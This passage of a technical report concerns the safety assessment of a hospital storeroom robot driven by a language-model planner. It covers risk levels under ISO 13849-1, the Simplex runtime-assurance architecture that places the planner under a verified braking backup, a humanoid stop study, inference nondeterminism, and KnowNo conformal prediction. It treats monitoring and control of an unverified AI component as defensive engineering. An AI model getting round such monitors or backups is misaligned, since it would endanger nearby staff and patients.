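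The next step is to estimate the risk using ISO 13849-1, which converts the answers to DGUV's three questions, about severity, exposure and avoidance, into a required performance level (PL). If the injury could be irreversible and exposure is frequent, the function needs PL d when people can usually get out of the way and PL e when they can't. Rare exposure lowers each of these by one level. According to *More safety for humans and machines*, a page from the sensor manufacturer SICK, the previous edition of the robot standard often required PL d for every safety function, while the 2025 edition sets each function's level based on its risk.

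The answers below are illustrative, and a real assessment would depend on the robot's weight, its speed and the building.

| Hazard | Estimated risk | Measure | Component relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base hits a porter | Irreversible injury, frequent exposure, usually avoidable: PL d | Protective stop, lower speed near people | Scanner, safety controller, drive circuits |
| The arm traps a hand against a shelf | Irreversible injury, rare exposure, hard to avoid: PL d | Force limit | Safety-rated controls in the arm |
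| A heavy box falls on someone | Irreversible injury, rare exposure, hard to avoid: PL d | Gripper that holds without power, heavy boxes on low shelves | Gripper, release circuit, storeroom layout |
| A patient receives the wrong drug | Possibly fatal, but the three questions do not fit | None yet | The planner |
| The robot or its load blocks the fire exit | Possibly fatal in a fire, but the three questions do not fit | Keep-out area, manual brake release | Navigation software, layout, staff |

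The measures can interfere with each other. A protective stop that cuts all power would also open a gripper that needs power to stay closed, so stopping the base to avoid hitting a porter could drop a box on him. A gripper held closed by a spring avoids this. The planner could also call "put the item down" while the arm is above someone's head, so the release circuit should require contact with a surface before the gripper opens.

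The robot could also block the fire exit. If someone steps in front of it while it is passing the door, the protective stop halts it there and the brakes hold it. Staff therefore need a way to release the brakes and push the robot aside. Part 1 of ISO 10218 has a clause on moving industrial robots without drive power (ISO, 2025). A keep-out area on the navigation map would prevent the planner from choosing to wait at the door, but navigation software is rarely safety-rated. It would be better to arrange the shelves so that no route passes the door.

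The three questions don't apply to the wrong-drug hazard because the patient is outside the danger zone. The method therefore gives no PL, and a developer could be tempted to leave the hazard out of the table.

### The Simplex architecture

The collision row depends on the Simplex architecture, in which an unverified controller runs the machine most of the time and a simple verified one takes over when the first is about to cause harm. In a doctoral thesis, Crenshaw (2008) traces the idea to Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity".

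*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove the same for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list only through a small verified program, which prevents it from adding, deleting or altering items. They then check that the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the check fails or the fast program exceeds its time limit, the slow program sorts the list, so the answer is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

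For a physical machine, it is often impossible to check whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is to check the state that the command would lead to. Let $R$ be the set of states from which the backup controller can still keep everyone safe, and let $F(x,u)$ be all the states that could follow from state $x$ under command $u$ before the next check. The decision rule is:

$$\text{run } u \ \text{ if } F(x,u) \subseteq R; \quad \text{otherwise run the backup}$$

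If the machine starts in $R$, every accepted command keeps it in $R$, and whenever the backup takes over, it can still succeed. On the storeroom robot, the backup is braking, and $R$ excludes states such as moving at full speed with a porter half a metre ahead. The planner, the skills and the motion controller make up the unverified part.

This argument doesn't depend on how the command was chosen, so it would hold even for a planner that chose skills at random. The developer can replace the language model without redoing the collision proof, although she would have to check that the new model doesn't trigger the stop far more often. For the same reason, the planner can stay outside the safety functions and, in TR 5469's terms, at usage level C.

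Aircraft have worked this way for decades. According to Sha, flight guidance systems are so complex that they reach only level C on aviation's software scale, yet they steer an autopilot certified to level A, the highest. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a simpler one derived from the 747, and the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the simpler one can handle.

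*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same arrangement for machines that use large language models. It separates capability from authority. The learned part proposes actions but may carry them out only while the safety conditions hold. The monitor can restrict a single action, for example by reducing speed, or transfer all control to the backup.

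Their paper is a research agenda and tests no robot, but others have tested the idea. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) applied it to path tracking by mobile robots. The robots stayed safe when the researchers injected faults and when a controller trained to imitate examples was driving. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaced advance verification of the backup with checks during operation. The researchers proved this version safe, and in one case study it prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

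*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two schools of thought on how much verification the backup needs. One places a heavy burden of proof on the backup, the monitor and the decision logic, while the other assumes nothing about the backup. For machines that work near people, the first approach is probably the only practical one, because the parts that stop the machine need a performance level anyway.

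Sha adds three conditions. Faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple part, the simple part must run on time, and it must keep working despite every fault the designers assumed could happen. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes how a fault in the operating system can crash the safety controller, leaving the machine unprotected. If the storeroom robot's stop were a program on the same computer as the planner, running out of memory could disable both. The stop therefore belongs on separate safety-rated hardware.

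### Protective stops, separation monitoring and force limits

Machine builders classify stops by what happens to the power. In a category 0 stop, the controls remove power from the motors immediately. In category 1, the motors brake the machine and then lose power, and in category 2 the power stays on after the machine has stopped. A protective stop can use any of these if the risk assessment supports it. With category 2, a safety-rated monitor must check that the machine stays still and cut the power if it moves. Category 2 suits a robot that stops often, since it can resume quickly when the porter has gone.

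Speed and separation monitoring lets the storeroom robot keep working with people nearby, whereas stopping whenever anyone is in the aisle would make it nearly useless during the day. A safety-rated sensor measures the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows down as that distance shrinks and stops if it falls below a minimum. The minimum depends on how fast people approach and how long the robot takes to stop, so engineers have to measure the stopping time on the real machine. Both the sensor and the program that sets the speed limit are part of the safety function.

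Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it too gentle to injure. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, distinguishes contact that clamps a body part from contact that only pushes it away. Clamping is worse because the person cannot move back. When the storeroom robot reaches into a shelf, a nurse's hand could be caught between the gripper and the shelf's upright, so the arm would have to meet the limits for clamping.

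Part 2 of the robot standard (ISO, 2025) includes both methods, along with an annex of contact limits and another on how to validate them. It avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be collaborative. Its introduction contrasts a small harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. A force limit adequate for an empty gripper would not prevent a cut from an unsheathed blade. The planner chooses what the gripper holds, so it can make a force limit inadequate even though it has no access to the arm's safety settings.

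It is doubtful that this standard applies to the storeroom robot. Part 1 excludes healthcare robots, as well as service robots in places open to the public (ISO, 2025). Its methods are still useful, but an assessor who classes the machine as a healthcare robot can't treat conformity with Part 1 as sufficient.

It is also easy to write a program that behaves like one of these functions without qualifying as one. *Predictive fatigue-aware human-robot collaboration* describes a robot that stops at a hand gesture and stays within a software-defined workspace. It classes both as research-layer behaviours because they run on sensors and controls without a safety rating. The storeroom planner's "wait" skill has the same status, so the assessor can't count it as a protective stop even if it stops the robot thousands of times without failing.

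### The Siemens study of a walking robot

The wheeled robot can stop safely because it stays upright without power, but a robot that balances on two legs would fall over. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) investigated what this means for certification. They work at Siemens, which makes the safety controller used in their experiment.

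The work cell measured 3 m by 1.5 m and held a Unitree G1, a two-legged humanoid robot. The robot walked between two workstations along a conveyor, picking up and dropping a one-inch cube. The conveyor closed off most of the cell, and a light curtain covered the open side. Breaking the light beams or pressing an emergency stop button was supposed to bring the robot to a balanced standstill, and a person had to reset the system before the robot could move again. The safety controller also ran the task, so no language model was involved.

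Ding and colleagues divided the safety function into detection, evaluation and reaction. The light curtain, the button and a safety-rated input module handled detection. The safety controller handled evaluation, which determined whether to demand a stop. Reaction began with a radio message over PROFIsafe, a protocol that detects lost, delayed or corrupted messages. Software on the robot received the message and sent the walking controller a halt command.

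The example of a complete calculation uses PFHD values from a Siemens example of an emergency stop on a conventional machine. The humanoid cell would need its own calculation.

| Stage of the reference emergency stop | PFHD under ISO 13849-1 | PFHD under IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction: two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
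| Total | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

Either total is well inside the band for PL e and SIL 3, and corresponds to one dangerous failure in more than 9,000 years of operation. Engineers can calculate a failure rate for the reaction stage because it consists of two contactors, heavy-duty switches that cut the motor power, and they know how many operations contactors last. If the first contactor sticks, the second still works, and the controller checks both.

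The humanoid has no contactors in that position, because cutting the power would make it fall. The rules for machine controls assume that a machine without power is safe, a mismatch that Ding and colleagues call the fail-passive gap. The humanoid's safe state is standing, which requires its balancing software, sensors and motors to keep working. That software is proprietary, and nobody has established its failure rate, how many of its faults it would detect, or what it does when one occurs. The computer that receives the stop message has no safety rating. Therefore, neither the reaction stage nor the safety function as a whole has a PFHD.

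Stopping faster is not always safer for a legged robot, because if it halts too abruptly, it can lose its balance and fall on the person it was trying to protect. If the demand to stop arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step before it can stand still. The stopping time therefore depends on when in the stride the demand arrives, and designers have to plan for the worst moment.

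In the experiment, the mechanical stop took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds, far longer than detection, evaluation and the radio message together. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case total at about 1.1 seconds. That figure matches a radio delay of 39 milliseconds, the top of the normal range. If the delay reaches 192 milliseconds, the most the system tolerates before it declares the connection lost, the total is closer to 1.3 seconds.

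They also interrupted the connection in four ways, three times each, by switching off the access point, disconnecting the antenna, disconnecting the cable and stopping the safety controller. In all 12 trials, the robot reached a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. The trials show that the mechanism works, but a robot that fell in one of every five such stops would have about a 7% chance of passing all 12. The reliability tests and a full measurement of stopping distances are still to come.

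Ding and colleagues discuss a learned monitor that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely and intervenes before it loses that ability. The monitor might prevent some falls, but the probability it estimates from data is not a PFHD. For now they suggest limiting the walking speed, keeping stop demands rare and physically guarding against falls. Cutting the power might be acceptable if a fence stood farther away than the robot could fall, but that isn't possible in a storeroom where nurses use the same aisles.

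The gap also weakens the case for leaving the planner out of the safety argument. On the wheeled robot, a poor plan mainly triggers the protective stop more often. On a humanoid, a plan that has the robot carry a heavy box quickly round a corner could also make the stop more likely to end in a fall.

### Hazards that no stop can detect

The Simplex argument requires a monitor that can detect when harm is close and a backup that can prevent it. The storeroom robot has both for collisions, but neither for delivering the wrong drug. The scanner cannot distinguish one drug from another, and braking doesn't help after the nurse has taken the box. Braking earlier may also cause harm if a patient urgently needs what the robot is carrying.

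Zheng and colleagues identify two more general obstacles. The first is a shortage of precise specifications. Monitoring requires a condition that a program can test, but safety requirements mostly come as regulations, procedures and unstated expectations. The second is that a check can be logically correct but rely on a wrong description of the world. If the stock database is out of date, a plan can pass every check and the robot will still fetch the wrong box.

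Some semantic hazards can nevertheless be reduced to quantities. Sha's example is a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient, who may press the button too often, but the pump as a whole must still be safe. Such pumps typically cap the dose and set a minimum time between doses, which works because an overdose can be measured by the amount of drug given over time. These limits would not help if someone had loaded the pump with the wrong drug.

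Researchers have built similar gates for language models outside robotics, without claiming the same guarantees. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate for changes that AI agents propose to cloud systems. The gate enforces the approval procedure but gives only probabilistic assurance against semantic mistakes. In *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for industrial advice, a language model proposes an action and an independent evaluator decides whether to admit it. The documentation states that the benchmark does not inherit the formal guarantees of verified runtime assurance.

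Preventing the robot from selecting the wrong drug therefore depends on the planner or on a plan check. Suppose two of the 20 plans an hour involve drugs, and the planner picks the wrong one once in 5,000 such requests. The robot would then select a wrong drug about every 2,500 hours. A check that misses one wrong drug in 1,000 would extend that interval to 2.5 million hours, but only if its errors are independent of the planner's. A check that compared the box with the plan instead of the original order would pass every wrong drug the planner named.

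### Removing semantic hazards by design

It is better to make a dangerous plan impossible than to detect it. One way is to limit what the robot's skills can do. If "put the item down" accepts any of 40 locations, the planner can leave a crate in front of the fire exit. The developer could prevent this by restricting the skill to the handover table, and could also allow "wait" only at three marked parking places. The robot would be less flexible, since nurses could no longer ask it to leave a box beside a trolley. The limits have to be in the program that executes the skills, because the planner could still break limits set only in its prompt.

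Giving the robot fewer skills does not solve the drug problem as long as it still has to handle drugs. The simplest remedy is to keep drugs out of the storeroom, or in a locked cabinet that the robot cannot open. The robot can still deliver syringes, gloves and dressings, which probably make up most of the work. An assessor should ask first about keeping drugs out of the robot's reach, because this removes the hazard without a new safety function or any evidence about the planner.

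If the hospital insists on drug deliveries, the cabinet can control which drug is released. The nurse orders from a list in the pharmacy system, and the cabinet unlocks only the drawer for that order. If the planner requests the wrong drawer, it stays shut. This is close to a Simplex arrangement, since the planner can only request a drug and a conventional device controls its release. Safety then depends on the pharmacy record, the person who fills the drawers, and the lock, all of which engineers and pharmacists know how to examine. The robot must also go straight to the right patient or ward, because delivering a drug to the wrong patient is as dangerous as delivering the wrong drug.

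Human confirmation is the easiest measure to add and the hardest to assess, because its value depends on what the nurse sees. If she approves a line of text before the robot leaves, she checks only the planner's description of the item, and the robot may grasp something else even when the text lists "5 ml". Scanning the box at handover lets her check the item itself against the order. She would be approving 20 plans an hour, and after several thousand correct deliveries she may well press the button without reading. A developer who assumes that nurses catch nine wrong drugs in ten should test this with deliberate errors, ideally after the staff have grown used to the robot.

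The storeroom holds no drugs, the robot puts things down only in fixed places, and its stop is certified. That leaves the planner to decide which shelf to visit, in what order, and what to do when an item is missing. It can still cause harm by delaying a delivery, for instance if it sends the robot to the wrong aisle while a patient waits for an airway kit. Stopping the robot would only lengthen the delay. The operating conditions should therefore exclude urgent supplies, and staff should keep these supplies within reach so that they don't need the robot to get them.

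## Controlling variation between runs

Even with drugs and urgent supplies excluded, the storeroom robot's planner may produce a different plan each time a nurse makes the same request. This variation complicates testing because the robot may not follow the plan an assessor saw. Developers can remove much of the variation by giving up some speed or flexibility, but the planner may then repeat a bad plan every time.

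### Where the variation comes from

A language model generates its answer as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A program called the decoder then picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities. Raising a setting called the temperature makes the decoder pick unlikely tokens more often, and at zero it always picks the most probable token.

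Random sampling is only one source of variation. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on AI agents, also trace variation to the server's calculations, the assembly of the prompt, the program that interprets the answer, and the changing environment. For the storeroom planner, the main sources are:

| Source | Storeroom example | Available control |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The decoder draws "shelf 3" in one run and "shelf 4" in the next | Set the temperature to zero or fix the random seed |
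| Batching | Other requests on the same server change how numbers are rounded | Process one request at a time, or fix the order of calculation |
| Hardware and software | A replacement processor rounds differently | Keep versions fixed and record them |
| Silent model updates | The supplier puts a new model behind the same name | Run a local copy of the model |
| Wording and scene description | A porter says "fetch" instead of "bring", or the battery reading changes | Standardise the prompt |

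A small difference between runs can grow as the robot works. If the planner picks shelf 4 instead of another shelf, the robot reads a different label, and that label goes into the next prompt. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random seed doesn't help with this kind of change, since a seed can't keep a database entry the same.

Silent updates are the hardest source of variation to control from outside. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and supplies an identifier that helps customers track changes to its system. The hospital could use the identifier to notice a change and stop the robot, but not to restore the old model.

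### How batching changes an answer

At temperature zero the planner should give the same plan every time, but in practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the variation to the number of requests the server processes together. Many engineers had blamed the processor's parallel cores, which may finish in a different order on each run. The paper shows that this explanation is mostly wrong, because repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) gave exactly the same result every time.

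The effect starts with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 8 to 1,000, it rounds the result to 1,010.

The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on how much work it has. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the nurse's request is the only one, the software splits the sum to keep two cores busy. One core adds a and b, the other adds c and d, and the software combines the results. If three other requests arrive at the same time, both cores can be kept busy without splitting any sums, so one core adds all four of the nurse's numbers in sequence. The two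 totals can differ in their last digits.

Servers group requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, because this uses the GPU more efficiently. The rounding in the calculations for the nurse's request therefore depends on how busy the server is, even though those calculations don't use text from other requests. Usually the difference is too small to matter. But if "shelf 3" and "shelf 4" have nearly equal probabilities, rounding can change which is more likely, and the decoder then picks the other shelf. Each token influences the ones after it, so the rest of the plan may change too.

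Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by giving a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were the same. A storeroom plan is much shorter than these 1,000-token answers, so it would probably vary less, but naming a different shelf matters more than describing Feynman's birthplace differently.

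LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies varying batch size as the largest source of differences between runs. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that the number and version of GPUs matter as well. The problem was worse in models that reason at length before answering, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning. A planner that writes out its reasoning is therefore more prone to these differences than one that outputs only skill calls.

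### Measured shifts in token probabilities

Comparing finished answers reveals a shift in token probabilities only when the shift changes a token. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities directly. They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of GPU, three from NVIDIA and one from Huawei. They batched each test question with 1, 3, 7 or 15 others and repeated each configuration 50 times.

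The researchers recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01% across the runs, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%. These figures understate the variation among plausible tokens, because most of the recorded tokens had almost no chance of being chosen. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted much more than those near 0 or 1, and the shifts grew with batch size. The pattern was similar for every model and GPU.

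The conversion from scores to probabilities explains the pattern. If only two tokens compete and the difference between their scores changes by a small amount $\Delta$, the probability $p$ of the first token changes by about

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

At $p = 0.5$ the multiplier is 0.25, while at $p = 0.99$ it is about 0.01. The same rounding error therefore shifts an evenly balanced choice about 25 times as much as a nearly certain one.

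Fu and colleagues suggest that developers may be able to estimate a model's sensitivity from the token probabilities of a single run. The storeroom developer could log the probability of each shelf number and have the robot ask a person when the two most likely shelves have similar probabilities. This would catch choices that batching could reverse, but not a wrong shelf with a probability of 0.99.

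### The cost of deterministic inference

One way to remove the batching effect is to make the GPU add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This is slower because the software can no longer choose the fastest order for each batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a small model on one GPU answered 1,000 requests in 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version, and 42 seconds with an improved one. Zhao and colleagues measured a larger slowdown. For a batch of 32 requests, the time to generate one token for each request rose from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds.

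Their own system, CoRun, reduced this to 32.6 milliseconds. It relies on most GPU programs giving a request the same result anywhere in a batch of a given size. CoRun processes each prompt alone and then generates answers in batches of a fixed size, such as 256, filling empty places with dummy entries. Across several workloads, it produced 15% to 324% more output per second than the fixed-order method.

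Zhao and colleagues tested 32 prompts on each of three models, first alone and then in a batch of 32, and the answers matched exactly. The answers were at most eight tokens long, shorter than most plans. For longer answers, the researchers rely on a mathematical proof, which assumes that the GPU programs behave as described. The guarantee doesn't extend to different hardware or software versions.

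CoRun suits busy servers. With only one active request, it became slower than the fixed-order method once the batch had more than 64 places, because nearly all the work went into dummy entries. The storeroom planner handles one request every three minutes, so its developer can more simply run the model on a dedicated computer and process one request at a time, which keeps the batch size at one. She must also fix the settings for splitting long prompts and reusing stored calculations, because Thinking Machines Lab found that these can change the order of addition too. The robot's plans may still change if the GPU fails and the hospital installs a different type.

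### Repeatability is not reliability

Suppose a porter asks the robot to fetch gloves from a drawer. In 2% of runs the planner leaves out "close the drawer", so the robot drives off and leaves the drawer sticking out into the aisle at shin height. The chance that ten runs of this request reveal the problem is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18$$

A developer who tries the request ten times will therefore miss the dangerous plan about 82% of the time. To see it at least once with 95% probability, she needs $n$ runs such that $0.98^n \le 0.05$, which gives

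$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3$$

or 149 runs. Testing 500 requests this thoroughly would take 74,500 runs. If porters made the glove request twice a day, the robot would leave the drawer open about once every 25 days. Even 149 clean runs are evidence about this request only, and a claim about the planner's failure rate across all requests needs confidence bounds based on a representative sample.

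With the temperature set to zero, the robot will close the drawer every time if that is the more probable next step. A different wording of the prompt may make leaving it open more probable, and the robot will then leave it open every time. If the developer has also removed the batching effect, she needs only one run to find out which happens for a particular prompt. This helps her reproduce an incident and confirm a correction.

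However, she learns only about that exact prompt. The prompt includes the scene description, so if it lists the battery level, a request at 81% charge is a different case from the same request at 80%. If it lists the time of day, hardly any prompt occurs twice. The developer can reduce the number of cases by leaving out details that the planner doesn't need, listing items in a fixed order, and giving the robot's position as a named place instead of coordinates. Nurses will still phrase requests in ways nobody has tested.

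Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* that a model can answer consistently and still be wrong. They asked models each multiple-choice question ten times and called an answer consistent if at least nine matched. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama-3.3-70b answered 98% of the questions consistently, but its consistent answer was wrong for 18% of all questions. Smaller models typically gave consistent answers to only 50% to 80% of the questions at low temperatures.

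Joshi and colleagues argue that deterministic inference should not be the default goal. They report that models that seem perfectly reliable on standard prompts often fail when instructions are rephrased or reordered, and that single deterministic runs underestimate rare dangerous outputs. Their point about testing applies to a storeroom robot, although the paper openly advocates randomness and much of what it values, such as varied lines of reasoning, matters little there. Even if the robot will run at temperature zero, the developer should also test with random sampling and many wordings, because a dangerous plan that appears in 2% of samples may become the most probable plan after a small change to the prompt.

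### Narrowing the output

Storing the model's weights (its learned parameters) on a computer that the hospital controls prevents the supplier from changing the model without notice. The developer can then treat the model, prompt, decoder settings and software as one version, and require re-approval if any of them changes. However, the planner keeps its existing mistakes, and the developer gives up the supplier's improvements, including fixes for known faults. The strongest models may also not be available to run locally.

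Restricted decoding stops the planner from naming a skill or location that doesn't exist. Before each choice, a conventional program works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted call and sets the probability of all others to zero. If $V$ is the set of permitted tokens and $p(t)$ is the model's original probability for token $t$, the new probability is

$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{u \in V} p(u)} \quad \text{for } t \in V, \qquad p'(t) = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

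SayCan gets a similar result by scoring only the skills on its list. With either method, every call names a real skill, but it may be the wrong one. The restriction can also turn a sensible answer into a bad action. Suppose the 5 ml syringes are out of stock and the robot has no skill for reporting this. The model gives a probability of 0.90 to an answer that reports the shortage, 0.06 to grasping the 10 ml box, 0.03 to asking for help, and 0.01 to other permitted calls. After the restriction removes the first answer, the probability of grasping the wrong box rises to 0.60. The developer should measure how much probability the restriction removes and have the robot ask a person when that amount is large.

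Voting means generating several plans and carrying out the one that most of them agree on. It makes occasional mistakes rarer, but it makes mistakes that occur in most plans even more frequent. In the drawer example, suppose the planner produces five plans with random sampling, and each has a 2% chance of being dangerous. The chance that at least three are dangerous is about 0.008%, or one in 13,000. If another wording makes 60% of the plans dangerous, however, the majority will be dangerous about 68% of the time.

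The votes also have to be comparable, because two safe plans that visit the same shelves in a different order would otherwise split the vote. A program should compare the skill calls and treat harmless differences as agreement, but someone has to define which differences are harmless. Agreement is stronger evidence when the sampling is more random. When Pinhanez and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, the share of Llama-3-8B's consistent answers that were correct rose from 81% to 94%. But the share of questions it answered consistently fell from 53% to 11%, so a robot that acted only on consistent answers would have to ask for help most of the time.

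The most restrictive option is to reuse approved plans. Staff review a plan for each common request, such as "take one box from a named shelf to the handover table", and the planner only selects a plan and fills in the shelf and item. If 30 plans covered 90% of requests, the robot would need only two new plans an hour instead of 20, and it could refer those to a person. The planner can still select the wrong plan or fill in the wrong item. An approved plan can also become unsuitable when the storeroom changes, for example if builders close an aisle it uses. Each plan therefore needs a list of conditions that a conventional program can check before the robot starts.

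### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

These methods give no principled rule for when the robot should ask for help. A fixed rule such as "ask if the best option's probability is below 0.8" relies on the model's probabilities being accurate, and they often aren't. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the threshold using cases with known answers. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied it to language-model planners in *Robots That Ask For Help*, with a system called KnowNo.

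KnowNo first has the language model write four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and adds E, "an option not listed here". It then asks the model which option is correct and records the probability of each letter. Comparing letters instead of whole sentences avoids a bias against longer sentences, which tend to have lower probabilities regardless of how good the steps are.

To calibrate the system, the developer collects $N$ cases from the robot's intended setting and labels the correct option in each. If $f(x_i)_{y_i}$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct option $y_i$ in case $x_i$, the case receives the score

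$$\kappa_i = 1 - f(x_i)_{y_i}$$

A high score means that the model considered the correct option unlikely. The developer chooses a permitted error rate $\epsilon$, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and takes the score in position

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score $\hat q$. For each new request, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least $1-\hat q$. If one option remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a person.

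With 300 calibration cases and 15% permitted error, $k$ is 301 × 0.85 = 255.85, rounded up to 256. Suppose the 256th smallest score is 0.83. The robot then keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.17. A nurse asks for "the small syringes", and the model gives 0.48 to the 2 ml box, 0.39 to the 5 ml box and 0.08 to the 10 ml box. Two options remain, so the robot asks which one she means. If the model had given 0.90 to the 2 ml box, only that box would remain, and the robot would fetch it without asking.

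If the new case comes from the same source as the 300 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 301 positions when all the scores are ranked. It therefore has a probability of at least 256/301, or about 85%, of falling within the first 256, in which case the correct option stays on the list. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, although the robot will then ask more questions.

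For plans with several steps, the calibration uses the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step in the sequence, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence rather than each step separately. If each step of an eight-step plan were independently right 85% of the time, the whole plan would be right only 27% of the time.

### What KnowNo achieved

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo in a simulation where an arm rearranged blocks and bowls in response to ambiguous requests. Over 200 trials per setting, its success rates stayed closer to the 85% target overall than those of the other methods. They then tried it on two real robots:

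| Trial | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | How often the robot asked | Completed without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm sorting toy food, several steps | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials | 38% |
| Mobile robot in an office kitchen, one step | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials | 51% |

The plans met the targets on both robots, and asking for help roughly doubled the share of completed sorting tasks. But only 76% of kitchen tasks succeeded, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes that the robot can carry it out. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model correctly describes the objects, so an outdated stock database would undermine it. Ren and colleagues propose that later versions of the calibration account for errors in vision and in the robot's skills.

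"Robots That Ask for Help" compared KnowNo with a form of voting that used 20 prompts, each with different worked examples. Voting performed well at some settings but took 20 times as much computation. In some cases none of the 20 prompts led the model to the correct option, so more votes for the same options wouldn't have helped.

Replacing the language model with GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E, left the share of correct plans at 87%, but the robot would have asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. At 67%, the storeroom robot would ask a nurse about 13 questions an hour. Ren and colleagues assumed that people answer correctly, which becomes less likely when questions come that often.

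### What the guarantee leaves out

The 85% is an average over cases like those in the calibration set. If night staff make 10% of the requests and the robot gets all of them wrong, it can still meet the target by getting nearly all the daytime requests right. If the hospital changes its stock or staff start using new abbreviations, the old calibration may no longer apply. The developer could calibrate separately for each shift or type of item, but she would need enough calibration cases for each group.

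The figure is also an average over the calibration sets that the developer might have collected. With 300 cases and 15% permitted error, one set in 100 would give a true success rate of about 80% or less. Ren and colleagues corrected for this by using 400 cases and a stricter threshold, so that the target held with 99% probability over the choice of calibration set.

Batching can also affect KnowNo. Its threshold will often fall in the middle range, where Fu and colleagues found the largest shifts. In the syringe example, an option at 0.17 could drop just below the threshold when the server is busy, and the robot would act without asking. Calibrating on the same server under normal load would include some of this variation, but calibrating on a quiet test server might not.

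The most serious limit for safety is the number of cases. The position $k$ can't exceed $N$, because the list has only $N$ scores. This requires

$$N \ge \frac{1}{\epsilon} - 1$$

or roughly one calibration case for every unit of $1/\epsilon$. With fewer cases, the only way to keep the guarantee is to leave every option on the list, so the robot asks every time. At 15% permitted error the minimum is six cases, and at one error in 10,000 it is 9,999. Even at the minimum, the threshold depends entirely on the worst case in the set, so a single badly misunderstood request could make the robot ask about almost everything.

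Ren and colleagues took about four hours to label 400 multi-step cases. At that speed, labeling 9,999 cases would take about 100 hours, which a developer could manage. PL d would correspond to a rate of one dangerous plan in 20 million, and labeling that many cases would take about 200,000 hours. KnowNo also counts any wrong plan as an error, so a harmless trip to the wrong shelf counts as much as a drawer left open in the aisle. KnowNo is a good way to resolve ambiguous requests, but the storeroom developer can't use it to show that dangerous plans are rare enough.

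## Checking plans against formal rules

A plan check can rule out a particular mistake because it tests every plan against written rules, whereas voting and KnowNo only make mistakes rarer. If the planner leaves a drawer open in 2% of glove requests, a correct rule about drawers catches every one of those plans, and would still do so if the share rose to 60%. But the check catches only the mistakes its rules describe, so someone has to write rules that accurately express what the hospital intended.

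### One rule, from plan to repair

One good candidate for a rule is that after opening a drawer, the robot must not drive until it has closed it. A program can't reliably check a plan against an English sentence, so the developer has to translate the rule into a formal language.

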